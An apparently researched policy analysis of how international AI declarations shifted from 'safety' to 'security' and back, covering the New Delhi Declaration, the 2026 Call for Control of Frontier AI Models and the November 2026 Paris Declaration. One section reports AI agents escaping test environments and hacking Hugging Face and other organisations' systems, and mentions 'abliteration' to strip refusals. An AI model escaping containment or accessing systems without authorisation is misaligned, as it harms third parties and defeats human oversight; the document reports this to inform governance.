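Within three months, Thian wondered in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* what would become of the network now that both governments were talking about security instead of safety. Brookings wrote in March 2026 that CAISI still convened it, even though the Trump administration opposed the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance. The administration may have kept the network but opposed the Dialogue because a group of technical bodies comparing test methods requires much less of a government than a forum on how the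 world should govern AI.

AISI and CAISI also had a separate memorandum that let them share research and tests. Neither the refusals in Paris nor the new names had ended this cooperation.

### A turn to defence or a protective name

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, objected to the British institute's turn towards defence. She argued that frontier models endanger national security when armed forces use them, because attackers can exploit the models' weaknesses and extract sensitive data. She warned that an institute that examined such systems superficially might give them a "clean chit" before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

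The second complaint, about lost work on social harms, came from people who commented on AISI's LinkedIn page and from the technology site The Register, whose sarcastic verdict Thian quoted. They pointed out that safety covers transparency, bias and responsible use as well as weapons and crime. Khlaaf's statement did not include this complaint.

The remit supports the second complaint. A scheme that funds solutions to bias is no substitute for an institute that can examine frontier models before the public gets them, though Kyle could reply that his department still worked on bias. The change also left nobody clearly responsible for the other social effects in the 2023 plan, such as psychological harm.

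The evidence for Khlaaf's complaint is mixed. The former GCHQ official's appointment fits it. So does the decision to announce AISI's new focus alongside an agreement on using AI in public services with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. But a different government unit negotiated that agreement, and Kyle described the defence laboratory's role as assessing dangerous capabilities, not approving models for military use. And if AISI keeps to its 2023 rule against declaring any system safe, it cannot give the kind of approval Khlaaf feared.

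The evidence on budget, access and published findings supports those who saw continuity in Britain. Some of them could also argue that "safety" had become a partisan word, and that dropping it protected the technical work from politics. This is plausible for AISI, which kept its funding and its access to American companies' models through a change of prime minister and then received much more money.

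The argument that a new name protected the institutes is much less convincing for CAISI. After the administration removed "safety" from the name, it dismissed a director over his former employer and stopped the institute from publishing. Perhaps Trump's officials would have closed an institute that kept the old name, but one that cannot publish its findings has not been protected much. Two institutes dropped the same word within four months of each other and then fared very differently, which suggests that the name mattered less than how ministers and officials treated them afterwards.

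Neither institute has a firm basis in law. AISI is a directorate of a government department, and Kyle could change its name and focus with an announcement. In late June 2026 a US House committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Transformer's sources said a House spending rule had stopped lawmakers from authorising as much as they wanted. A more ambitious draft would have allowed $100 million and moved CAISI out of NIST, but it also limited state AI laws in a way most Democrats would not accept.

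## Why both governments signed in New Delhi

India published the New Delhi Declaration on 21 February 2026, with the United States and the United Kingdom among its endorsers. The declaration imposed no obligations and left out nearly everything the Americans had reportedly disliked in the Paris Statement. Washington gave up very little by endorsing it and pleased India, which had joined an American technology alliance the day before. Britain's reasons are harder to establish because ministers do not seem to have given any.

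### What the governments agreed to

The declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, has a short passage on each of the summit's seven themes. In each passage, governments describe what AI could do and then mention a charter, platform or handbook that came out of the preparations.

| Theme | Product | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Took note of it |
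| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for spreading successful uses of AI | Took note of it |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, for sharing tools and benchmarks, with a guidance note | Recognised its development |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Took note of it |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge | Took note of its development |
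| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook | Took note of them |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook | Recognised that the principles "would guide us"; took note of the playbook |

In the New Delhi declaration, governments "take note" six times and "recognize" something six times. Noting a document is weaker than endorsing it, and the EU seems to have relied on that difference. According to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), the EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support for some of the products because it thought they duplicated UN work.

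The words "we will" appear only once in the New Delhi declaration, where governments say they will work to foster "shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty". At Bletchley, they had used a phrase about national circumstances to protect their freedom to regulate differently. Sovereignty is a broader reservation, and it qualifies an already modest promise. Lawyers also have less to infer about legal force than they did from the Bletchley text, because governments describe the charter, the Trusted AI Commons and the summit's guidelines in general as "non-binding".

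Only the security passage touches on the dangers of AI. In it, governments call for a better understanding of "security aspects" and recognise the importance of "security in AI systems", "industry-led voluntary measures", and technical solutions and policy frameworks "that enable innovation". They don't name a threat or ask any government or developer to address one. "Security in AI systems" most naturally means protecting the systems from attackers, which is what British officials meant by AI security in 2023. It does not clearly cover someone using a secure model to design a weapon.

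Companies promised less in New Delhi than they had in Seoul, where their commitments were about severe risks. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and India's Sarvam AI agreed to use anonymised data on how people use AI to study its effects on jobs, and to evaluate their models in more languages. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the commitments as voluntary. DGA Group noted that the language promise extends to safety testing. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, found no overt mention of the earlier summits' attempts to coordinate government action on risk.

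### How the wording changed

Negotiators had settled the substance of the text by 10 February, well before the leaders met. That day the EU's member states received a version marked "revised", the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which matches the final text apart from spelling, grammar and placeholders for the names of countries. The version that Mint's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by 88 nations, global organisations* (2026) printed on the day of publication repeats the draft's mistake "will work to fostering", which the Indian ministry's copy corrects. "Revised" implies at least one earlier version, but none seems to be public.

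According to DGA Group, a consultancy that advises companies on government policy, a proposed "AI Safety Commons" became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations, and the final text did not include "inclusivity", although Prime Minister Narendra Modi had made it a central theme of his speech. DGA Group attributed the softening to "external pressure" but did not say whose, and it cited no source for the earlier name.

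The names of the summit's working groups support the account. CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) announces an official event held that December by the working group on "Safe & Trusted AI". Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* lists that group and another on "inclusion for social empowerment". The matching headings in the declaration are "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment", so somebody had replaced "safe" and "inclusion", the two ideas that DGA Group singled out. These names are better evidence than an unsourced report, although they don't confirm the original name of the Commons.

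India probably did not want "inclusion" removed. Perrigo saw government posters all over Delhi saying that for India, AI stood for "ALL INCLUSIVE". The summit's three guiding ideas were people, planet and progress, but the declaration refers to them only as "the three Sutras", so the word "planet" never appears either.

The pressure most likely came from the United States. Before the Paris summit, Transformer had identified "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability" as words that might stop the Trump administration from signing. In New Delhi, the White House's Michael Kratsios called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions". The American government had dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute, and the phrase "secure and trusted AI" also appears in the statement it signed with India that week. Britain might have preferred "secure" to "safe" too, since it had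 made the same change to AISI's name. But it had no objection to inclusion, since the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* promised to make AI "more inclusive and accessible" through support for 40 African languages.

None of this proves that an American official asked for the changes. India had co-chaired the Paris summit, where the United States did not sign the declaration, so its negotiators may have removed the words before anyone complained. They had good reason to, because a second declaration without American support would have been a poor result for a host that wanted to be taken seriously in AI. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Perrigo that frontier development is concentrated in the United States, with a little in China, and that the rest of the world has hardly any leverage.

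India may also have wanted the emphasis on voluntary measures. In January, *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* (Lele and Pradhan, 2026), a paper from an Indian defence think tank, had recommended "accountable voluntary mechanisms". The declaration's measures were voluntary, but it included nothing to make them accountable.

Much of the technical work on safety went ahead under the new label. CPPR's *India AI Summit* describes the Trusted AI Commons as an open collection of "technical AI safety resources", including benchmarks and tools for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Carnegie Endowment presented its interview with Balaraman Ravindran, a co-chair of the working group, as a correction to the idea that India had left frontier risks behind. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that "safety and trust are at the centre", according to Financial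 Express' *AI summit ends with vision for collaborative AI*. The Commons supports these claims, though DGA Group noted in late February that it had yet to launch. But Vaishnaw's remark does not fit the declaration, which never mentions safety.

### Who endorsed it

The Indian ministry's final list has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Early reports gave lower figures, partly because governments were still joining and partly because some reporters left out the two organisations.

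On Friday 20 February, Vaishnaw expected at least 70 signatories. India then delayed publication by a day to collect more, according to an AFP report carried by Free Malaysia Today. On Saturday, AFP counted 86 countries and Mint counted 88 endorsers. TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* explains the difference, listing 86 countries and two international organisations. By 23 February the total had reached 89, according to MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) then reported "89 countries and the EU", which was either an error or a sign that two more countries had joined.

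In June, Sina's *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署* (2026) put the number of parties at 91 and explained that countries and organisations had kept joining after the first 80 or so. It calls the summit recent, however, so the figure is probably older than the page. By 12 March, Brookings had described the United States as joining 91 others, which matches the final total of 92.

Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the declaration, as did Iran and Israel. China endorsed it too, although it was nearly absent from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year. The more governments disagree on other matters, the less they can commit to in a shared text, and this one had to be acceptable to all five.

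### Rejecting global governance and signing anyway

Kratsios told the summit on 20 February: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI policy should be "local" because it had to serve the needs of particular people, and he warned against "bureaucracies and centralized control". A day later, his government was on the list of endorsers.

If the declaration commits nobody to anything, signing it did not contradict Kratsios's position. He was rejecting international bodies and rules that could override national decisions. The declaration creates none, and it doesn't contain the word "governance". Taking note of a voluntary charter gives international officials no power over American companies. The EU could endorse the same words for nearly the opposite reason. The European Commission associated its endorsement with "strengthening global AI governance" in *European Union endorses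 Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026). The text is compatible with both views, so neither side had to give up its own.

Signing fits less well with Kratsios's advice, in the same speech, that countries not join international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The declaration sacrifices no self-determination, but it is hard to see what it does beyond the symbolic. He did not mention the declaration in the speech, so although his principles allowed the United States to sign, they do not explain why it wanted to.

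The United States more likely signed because of its relationship with India. On the day of the speech, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for securing the supply of chips and minerals, and signed a bilateral statement called the AI Opportunity Partnership. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) described the move as a reset after disputes over tariffs and India's purchases of Russian oil. Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, also thought the agreements helped renew the two countries' technology relationship after a turbulent 2025. Refusing to endorse Modi's declaration would have spoiled the occasion over a text that committed the United States to nothing.

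The bilateral statement is also much closer to what the administration believes. In the text printed by Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026), the two governments want to move beyond "the paralysis of fear" and pursue an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". They "pledge" to adopt regulation that promotes technology and investment, a stronger verb than any in the summit declaration. They also share the belief that "a significant risk" for the free world is failing to lead in AI, and not the advance of AI itself. (NDTV's *India, US unveil ambitious AI pact to shape global tech order* turned this into the "greatest" risk, which overstates it.)

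The summit also gave the United States a chance to sell its AI abroad. Kratsios defined sovereignty in AI as "owning and using best-in-class technology", preferably American, and told countries not to try to build everything themselves. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the Treasury was starting a fund at the World Bank to help countries overcome barriers to adopting AI, and other agencies were also offering finance. A declaration in favour of the "wide-scale diffusion" of AI suited that goal. The Paris Statement had also supported wider access, but it included commitments to sustainability and the UN.

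The New Delhi text no longer includes those commitments. It mentions neither the UN nor existential risk, two subjects to which the United States had objected in Paris, according to the European Policy Centre. The signatories acknowledge AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources, but the remedy they propose is more efficient AI, which companies want anyway because it is cheaper to run.

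The US administration evidently had no objection to multilateral declarations as such, since it later collected signatures for its own message. In June 2026, 35 nations signed a wider version of the AI Opportunity statement, the American official Jacob Helberg said in a post quoted by South Asian Herald (2026). The wording was milder. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* has "fair competition" where the version with India had "free enterprise", and its signatories only "express our desire" for an approach that promotes innovation. In November, the United States, India and eight other countries signed a declaration on AI supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

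### Britain's unexplained signature

David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, represented Britain in New Delhi. Before the summit he spoke of unlocking AI's benefits "while baking in robust and fair safety standards", ThePrint reported. In *Why the UK wants to partner with India's AI innovators*, published in the Hindustan Times that week, he wrote that Britain wanted to "test and understand the technology before we regulate it". These are reasons to attend a summit, but they don't explain why Britain endorsed a declaration without safety standards a year after refusing one for being unclear about global governance and weak on national security.

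Britain had negotiated over the Paris declaration before refusing to sign it. In March 2025 Feryal Clark, a technology minister, told Parliament that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security, but had failed to get agreement on every part. The New Delhi text can therefore be compared with what the government had wanted in Paris.

The New Delhi text does better than the Paris Statement on opportunity, which takes up most of the new text. Security, the British government's preferred word, now has its own heading, but the section has no more substance than there was in Paris. Whether the new text is better on global governance depends on what ministers had meant by "practical clarity". If they disliked the Paris Statement's support for UN projects, the New Delhi text solves the problem by dropping the subject, but if they wanted governments to settle who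 would do what, it is worse.

Britain also had reasons unrelated to the wording. It had made a free trade agreement with India the year before, and nine British universities were opening campuses there. Lammy described "the most extraordinary year of a relationship", according to Hindustan Times' *India, UK bet on sovereignty to define the AI race*. His government was also spending £58 million on AI for developing countries, which fitted a declaration about access. Every other G7 country, including the United States, endorsed the text, so refusing would have left Britain as the only G7 country outside it and offended India. Together, these reasons seem to explain Britain's decision better than any improvement in the text.

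### What the American endorsement was worth

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, had expected little from the summit. In January, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that the original vision of a safety summit had become diluted over time. After the declaration came out, Kak told AFP that its broad support, especially from the United States, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and did not meaningfully protect the public.

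She is right that companies had nothing to fear from the New Delhi text. But the Paris Statement placed no duty on companies either, and the United States refused to sign it. So industry's wishes can't explain why the American position changed, but the lack of references to the UN and sustainability in the New Delhi text might.

Brookings read the endorsement more hopefully, as a possible sign of "some openness to voluntary and non-binding cooperation" from an administration that rejects binding international rules. The Paris Statement is a problem for this view too, since it was just as nonbinding. Any openness seems to have extended only to voluntary texts whose content the administration liked. Brookings also noted that Kratsios had called for both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks, but he was talking about US domestic policy.

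Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that what mattered most was "that there are any commitments at all". He wanted countries to turn them into binding law, but the declaration contains no commitment specific enough to write into a law.

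## How safety declarations returned after the AI incidents of 2026

In New Delhi, governments endorsed a declaration that never mentioned safety. Seven months later, leaders began signing texts about keeping AI under human control. The two main ones are the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, launched at the UN on 21 September 2026, and the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026. Britain signed the Paris Declaration but was not among the Call's first signatories. The United States and China were missing from both. The US government preferred a voluntary accord with American companies and direct talks with China.

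### What changed over the summer

In July, OpenAI said that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, and the Associated Press reported that by 25 September the company had paused training of its latest models.

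At Bletchley, governments had described loss of control as an abstract possibility. By September 2026, leaders could point to organisations that AI agents had attacked without being told to. They could also quote the industry. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned on 8 September that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance above 10 per cent. Days later, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development. A letter that Fortune (2026) covered in July had already asked for tools to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at once.

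The link between these events and the new declarations is unusually well documented. In the September text, leaders wrote about AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems" and about warnings from scientists and executives. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the newspaper VG that he had acted because of concerns AI companies had raised, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). It's hard to say whether the incidents or the warnings mattered more, because the incidents did much to make the warnings believable.

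### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call during the UN General Assembly. It fits on a page. In the copy published as President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
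- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

"Mandatory" is an odd word in the first request, because the leaders addressed it to companies, and only a government can make a test mandatory for a company. None of the leaders promised to do that. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) also noted that they had not specified the thresholds, founded an agency or set up a testing regime. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready by February 2025, but none had been agreed when the leaders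 called for an institution to act on them.

Twenty-two people signed at the launch, representing the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which is probably why InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) counted 22 countries. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

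The Call lacked the Bletchley group's most powerful members, but half of its 20 countries, including Finland and Norway, had not been on the Bletchley list individually, although the EU's endorsement had covered some of them. Most of the signatories have no frontier developer, but agents built elsewhere can still hack them, so they have a reason to want those agents tested. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave a similar reason for signing, writing on Facebook that the risks "cross borders".

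Stubb shaped the text so that the United States and China might eventually join. He preferred a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. According to InfoCom, he told Politico that he had left the body's form open so that doubts about the UN would not stop the initiative. The organisers also chose not to ask for a pause or a slowdown, even though several company heads had just done so.

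The United States stayed out despite these concessions. Michael Kratsios had told the New Delhi summit that the country "totally" rejected global governance of AI, and an international institution with powers of verification is close to that, whatever its form. The United States has not given this objection as its reason for staying out, but it probably played a part.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call on the day it launched. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that he also welcomed a brief on AI safety and loss of human control from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Governments had backed plans for this panel in the Paris Statement of February 2025, which did not mention loss of control.

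Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thought the leaders had misunderstood the problem and were losing control of companies, not of a technology. A worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, he said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, while the companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already had, including those against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. The EU's members could act sooner at home than through the UN. But hacking laws may be harder to use than he suggested, because they usually depend on a person's intent, and in these cases the developers say no person chose the target.

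### Why Britain held back in September

Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, gave his first General Assembly speech the day after the launch and made AI a main subject. He wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" between countries. According to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, he did not want to be a "doom monger", but he also did not want to welcome AI without further safeguards. He was about to meet Donald Trump for the first time and wanted to reassure him that Britain would avoid both extremes.

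Darren Jones, who had served in Keir Starmer's cabinet, publicly urged Burnham to sign. He thought the government wanted to stay "in lock step with the United States" partly because AISI had special access to American models. An unnamed Labour MP had made a similar argument to The Guardian after the Paris summit in 2025. Jones's opinion carries more weight because he gave his name and had recently been in government, but he was still describing what he believed ministers were thinking. He saw no conflict between signing and keeping the access, and suggested that Britain could broker an agreement with Washington on how to apply the Call.

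An honest broker also has an ordinary diplomatic reason not to join one side before the talks begin. Burnham did not object to anything the leaders had asked for. When Britain and Canada announced a renewed partnership on AI in October, they mentioned that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had signed the Call, but did not say that Burnham had.

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

France had also stayed out of the Call. Seven weeks later, Emmanuel Macron held his own meeting, partly by video, with about 50 participants. They included the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and senior figures from seven companies, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The meeting followed up on conversations between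 leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian in June.

The French presidency called the resulting text the "Paris Call for the safety of artificial intelligence", while the Dutch foreign ministry published it as the "Paris Declaration on AI safety and security". dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen* used both names for a single text, and the commitments and date it reported match those on the Dutch page.

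The number of signatories is less clear. The page published as the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies:

- **Countries:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

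Macron has given a higher figure for the Paris Call, 18 leaders and 11 heads of AI companies. The document stayed open for new signatures, so both figures could be right for different dates. But the Dutch list also has 18 countries and companies combined, so somebody may have mixed up the two totals. The first list from the Élysée, which dpa-AFX reported, had only six countries, without Britain, Japan or Sierra Leone. It was probably an early version, since the Dutch page gives 9 November as the date of signature for all nine countries.

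The United States took part but did not sign. Bessent may be missing from the list of leaders because he is a treasury secretary, not a head of government, but that doesn't explain why the country is missing. China is not listed among the signatories or among the governments that the Élysée named as taking part. The EU was also absent, although its Commission president had signed the Call, and dpa-AFX wondered whether Macron was bypassing Brussels.

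Most of the text is about testing models, sharing information and deciding who is responsible for what. Policymakers, researchers and developers are to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focusing on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing tools and stress-test results. They also recognised a role for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, apparently the network of AI safety institutes under a new name.

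Developers committed to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also committed to building mechanisms to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". Covering training and internal use matters because the summer's incidents happened in testing, before any customer was involved. Developers also acknowledged the risk that people remove a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", a way of editing a model so that it stops refusing requests. This risk mainly concerns open models, which some signatories publish.

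The policymakers made only one commitment separately from the others, to provide confidential channels where employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. They were more cautious on liability, and only "recognize the need" for legal frameworks to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm. ABC Color, relaying the Élysée, reported this as a commitment to clarify responsibility. The Élysée's summary also left out qualifiers on the developers' agreement to support independent evaluation, which applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test its models could therefore meet this commitment without changing its practices.

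The French presidency presented the document as the first to bring together companies' commitments to an international response to frontier risks. Sixteen companies had already made commitments on severe risks in Seoul, and the Paris signatories cite them. The new element is that governments and companies signed the same document. The drawback is that "we" sometimes means all of them, and it is not always clear who has promised what.

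Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI all joined the Seoul commitments but are missing from the Dutch list. Any common framework for testing frontier models would be badly incomplete without them.

### Compared with Bletchley

| | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Paris Declaration of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | 9 countries, without the US and China |
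| Companies | None | 9 |
| Worst harm named | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "large-scale damages" |
| Model testing | Each country develops its own measures | A common framework and a public repository of findings |
| Serious incidents | No provision | Shared classification and timely reporting |
| Shutting down a model | No provision | Developers commit to build the mechanisms |
| Whistleblowers | No provision | Governments commit to confidential channels |
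| Deadlines and penalties | None | None |

The governments at Bletchley described a danger and agreed to study it. The Paris signatories of 2026 described what people should do about it, and an outsider could check some of the results, such as whether a public repository exists in a year's time. The firmest verb at Bletchley was "resolve", whereas in the new text the signatories "commit" or "are committed" to something nine times.

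However, neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration of November 2026 contains "catastrophic", Bletchley's best-known word, although both followed public warnings that AI might kill everyone. The signatories may have thought it more persuasive to describe attacks that had already happened than to predict worse ones. They may also have wanted to accommodate governments that dislike talk of doom, as Burnham said he did.

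The new text is as hard to enforce as the old one. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the Élysée's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions, and the full declaration has none either. The signatories did not set a threshold, require a test before a model's release or promise to pass a law. They are only "exploring whether" a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, a reservation governments had also written into the Bletchley text.

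In the sentence that sounds most like regulation, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. This commitment requires little in a country that has set no such standards for frontier models. Britain still had no general law on frontier AI when it signed.

The companies promised less on one point than they had in 2024. In Seoul they said they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. In Paris they agreed to have a way of shutting a model down, but did not commit to using it in any particular circumstances. The Seoul commitments still stand for the companies that made them, so the new text omits the earlier promise without withdrawing it.

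The loss of breadth is harder to make up for. The British government opened its announcement of the Bletchley Declaration, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), by stressing that the United States, China and the EU had all agreed. Most frontier models come from American and Chinese companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft can make voluntary commitments without their government, but no Chinese developer signed in Paris.

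On 23 November, other governments meeting at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, called for a framework for managing the risks of AI.

### The American alternative

By late July, the Trump administration had spent two months restricting some advanced AI systems and releasing others selectively, with few rules and little transparency, Fortune reported. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks because of export controls. But the administration resisted committing itself to a rule in advance. Trump posted in September that the only "guardrails" AI needs are a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasted this with the British government's position. The post describes the summer's policy quite well, since officials had been deciding case by case which models could be released.

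On 29 September, Trump signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. NDTV Profit reported that it covers internal controls and outside auditors, and that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press reported that he vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. He was thus willing to ask companies to accept more scrutiny but not to slow down, and the leaders who signed the Call hadn't asked for a slowdown either.

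Companies accept outside scrutiny under both the American accord and the Paris Declaration of November 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Declaration. The administration seems to have stayed out of the Paris Declaration because it wants to make such arrangements itself, with American companies, and not share them with other governments or a UN body. An objection to independent evaluation seems a less likely reason, since the accord also involves outside scrutiny.

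China was the exception, since no arrangement among American companies can cover it. In September, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed an emergency mechanism for telling each other about serious AI incidents, to keep an accident or misunderstanding from becoming a national security crisis. By mid-November it was still not working, and the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, people briefed on the talks told Reuters. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which relayed the Reuters report, said Trump and Xi Jinping were expected to discuss the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the two sides would use the talks there to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

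Sharing test methods with China is more than the United States offered anyone in Paris. The mechanism would be more useful in an emergency than a declaration, provided that officials on both sides answer. But it would not help a third country if an agent attacked one of its hospitals or ministries, whereas the signatories of the Call wanted governments in general to share reporting.

The United States does support some AI declarations. On 15 November, in the week between the Paris meeting and the Shenzhen summit, it signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains with Britain and eight other countries. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) describes plans for working groups on innovation policy, adoption, supply chains and security. "Security" here means stopping the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and protecting ports, power and networks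 from attack. The threats come from hostile states and thieves, not from the models. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed what VOA paraphrased as "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI.

Britain signed in Paris and in San Francisco within six days. It could easily do both because concerns about rogue agents and stolen chips are compatible.

### Burnham's plan for the G20

Britain moved closer to the safety camp during the autumn but kept the vocabulary that Starmer's government had chosen. In October 2026, for example, it renewed its May 2024 "Science of AI Safety Partnership" with Canada as a partnership on "AI security". According to the text in St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, the two countries will develop compatible security standards, share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and hold regular exchanges on what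 frontier models can do. They will also explore swapping staff and coordinating their evaluations. Both countries already have institutes that test models, so they can start this work sooner than nine governments can build a common framework.

Burnham gave his fullest account to the Liaison Committee of senior MPs on 30 November. He relied on a letter from AISI, which was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He was most worried about recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better ones with little or no human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes AISI's view that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months".

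The subject had also become more urgent at home the week before, when hackers forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham said that AI tools had enabled the attack, though investigators had not established who was responsible. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The attack on the department was presumably deliberate, unlike the summer's incidents, in which developers lost control of their own agents. Burnham did not always distinguish between these two dangers, but the Bletchley Declaration had covered both.

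He proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes G20 leaders will agree in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. 10 Downing Street listed four guardrails for it:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
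- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves good ends such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The second and third are close to what leaders had requested in the Call, and Burnham's central principle, that humans "must always retain control" of AI, is nearly the same as theirs. So by the end of November he was campaigning for much of a text he had not signed in September. He had also signed the Paris Declaration of November 2026, whose signatories count the Call among the efforts that laid the groundwork for cooperation. He mainly left out the international institution, which was also the part Washington was least likely to accept.

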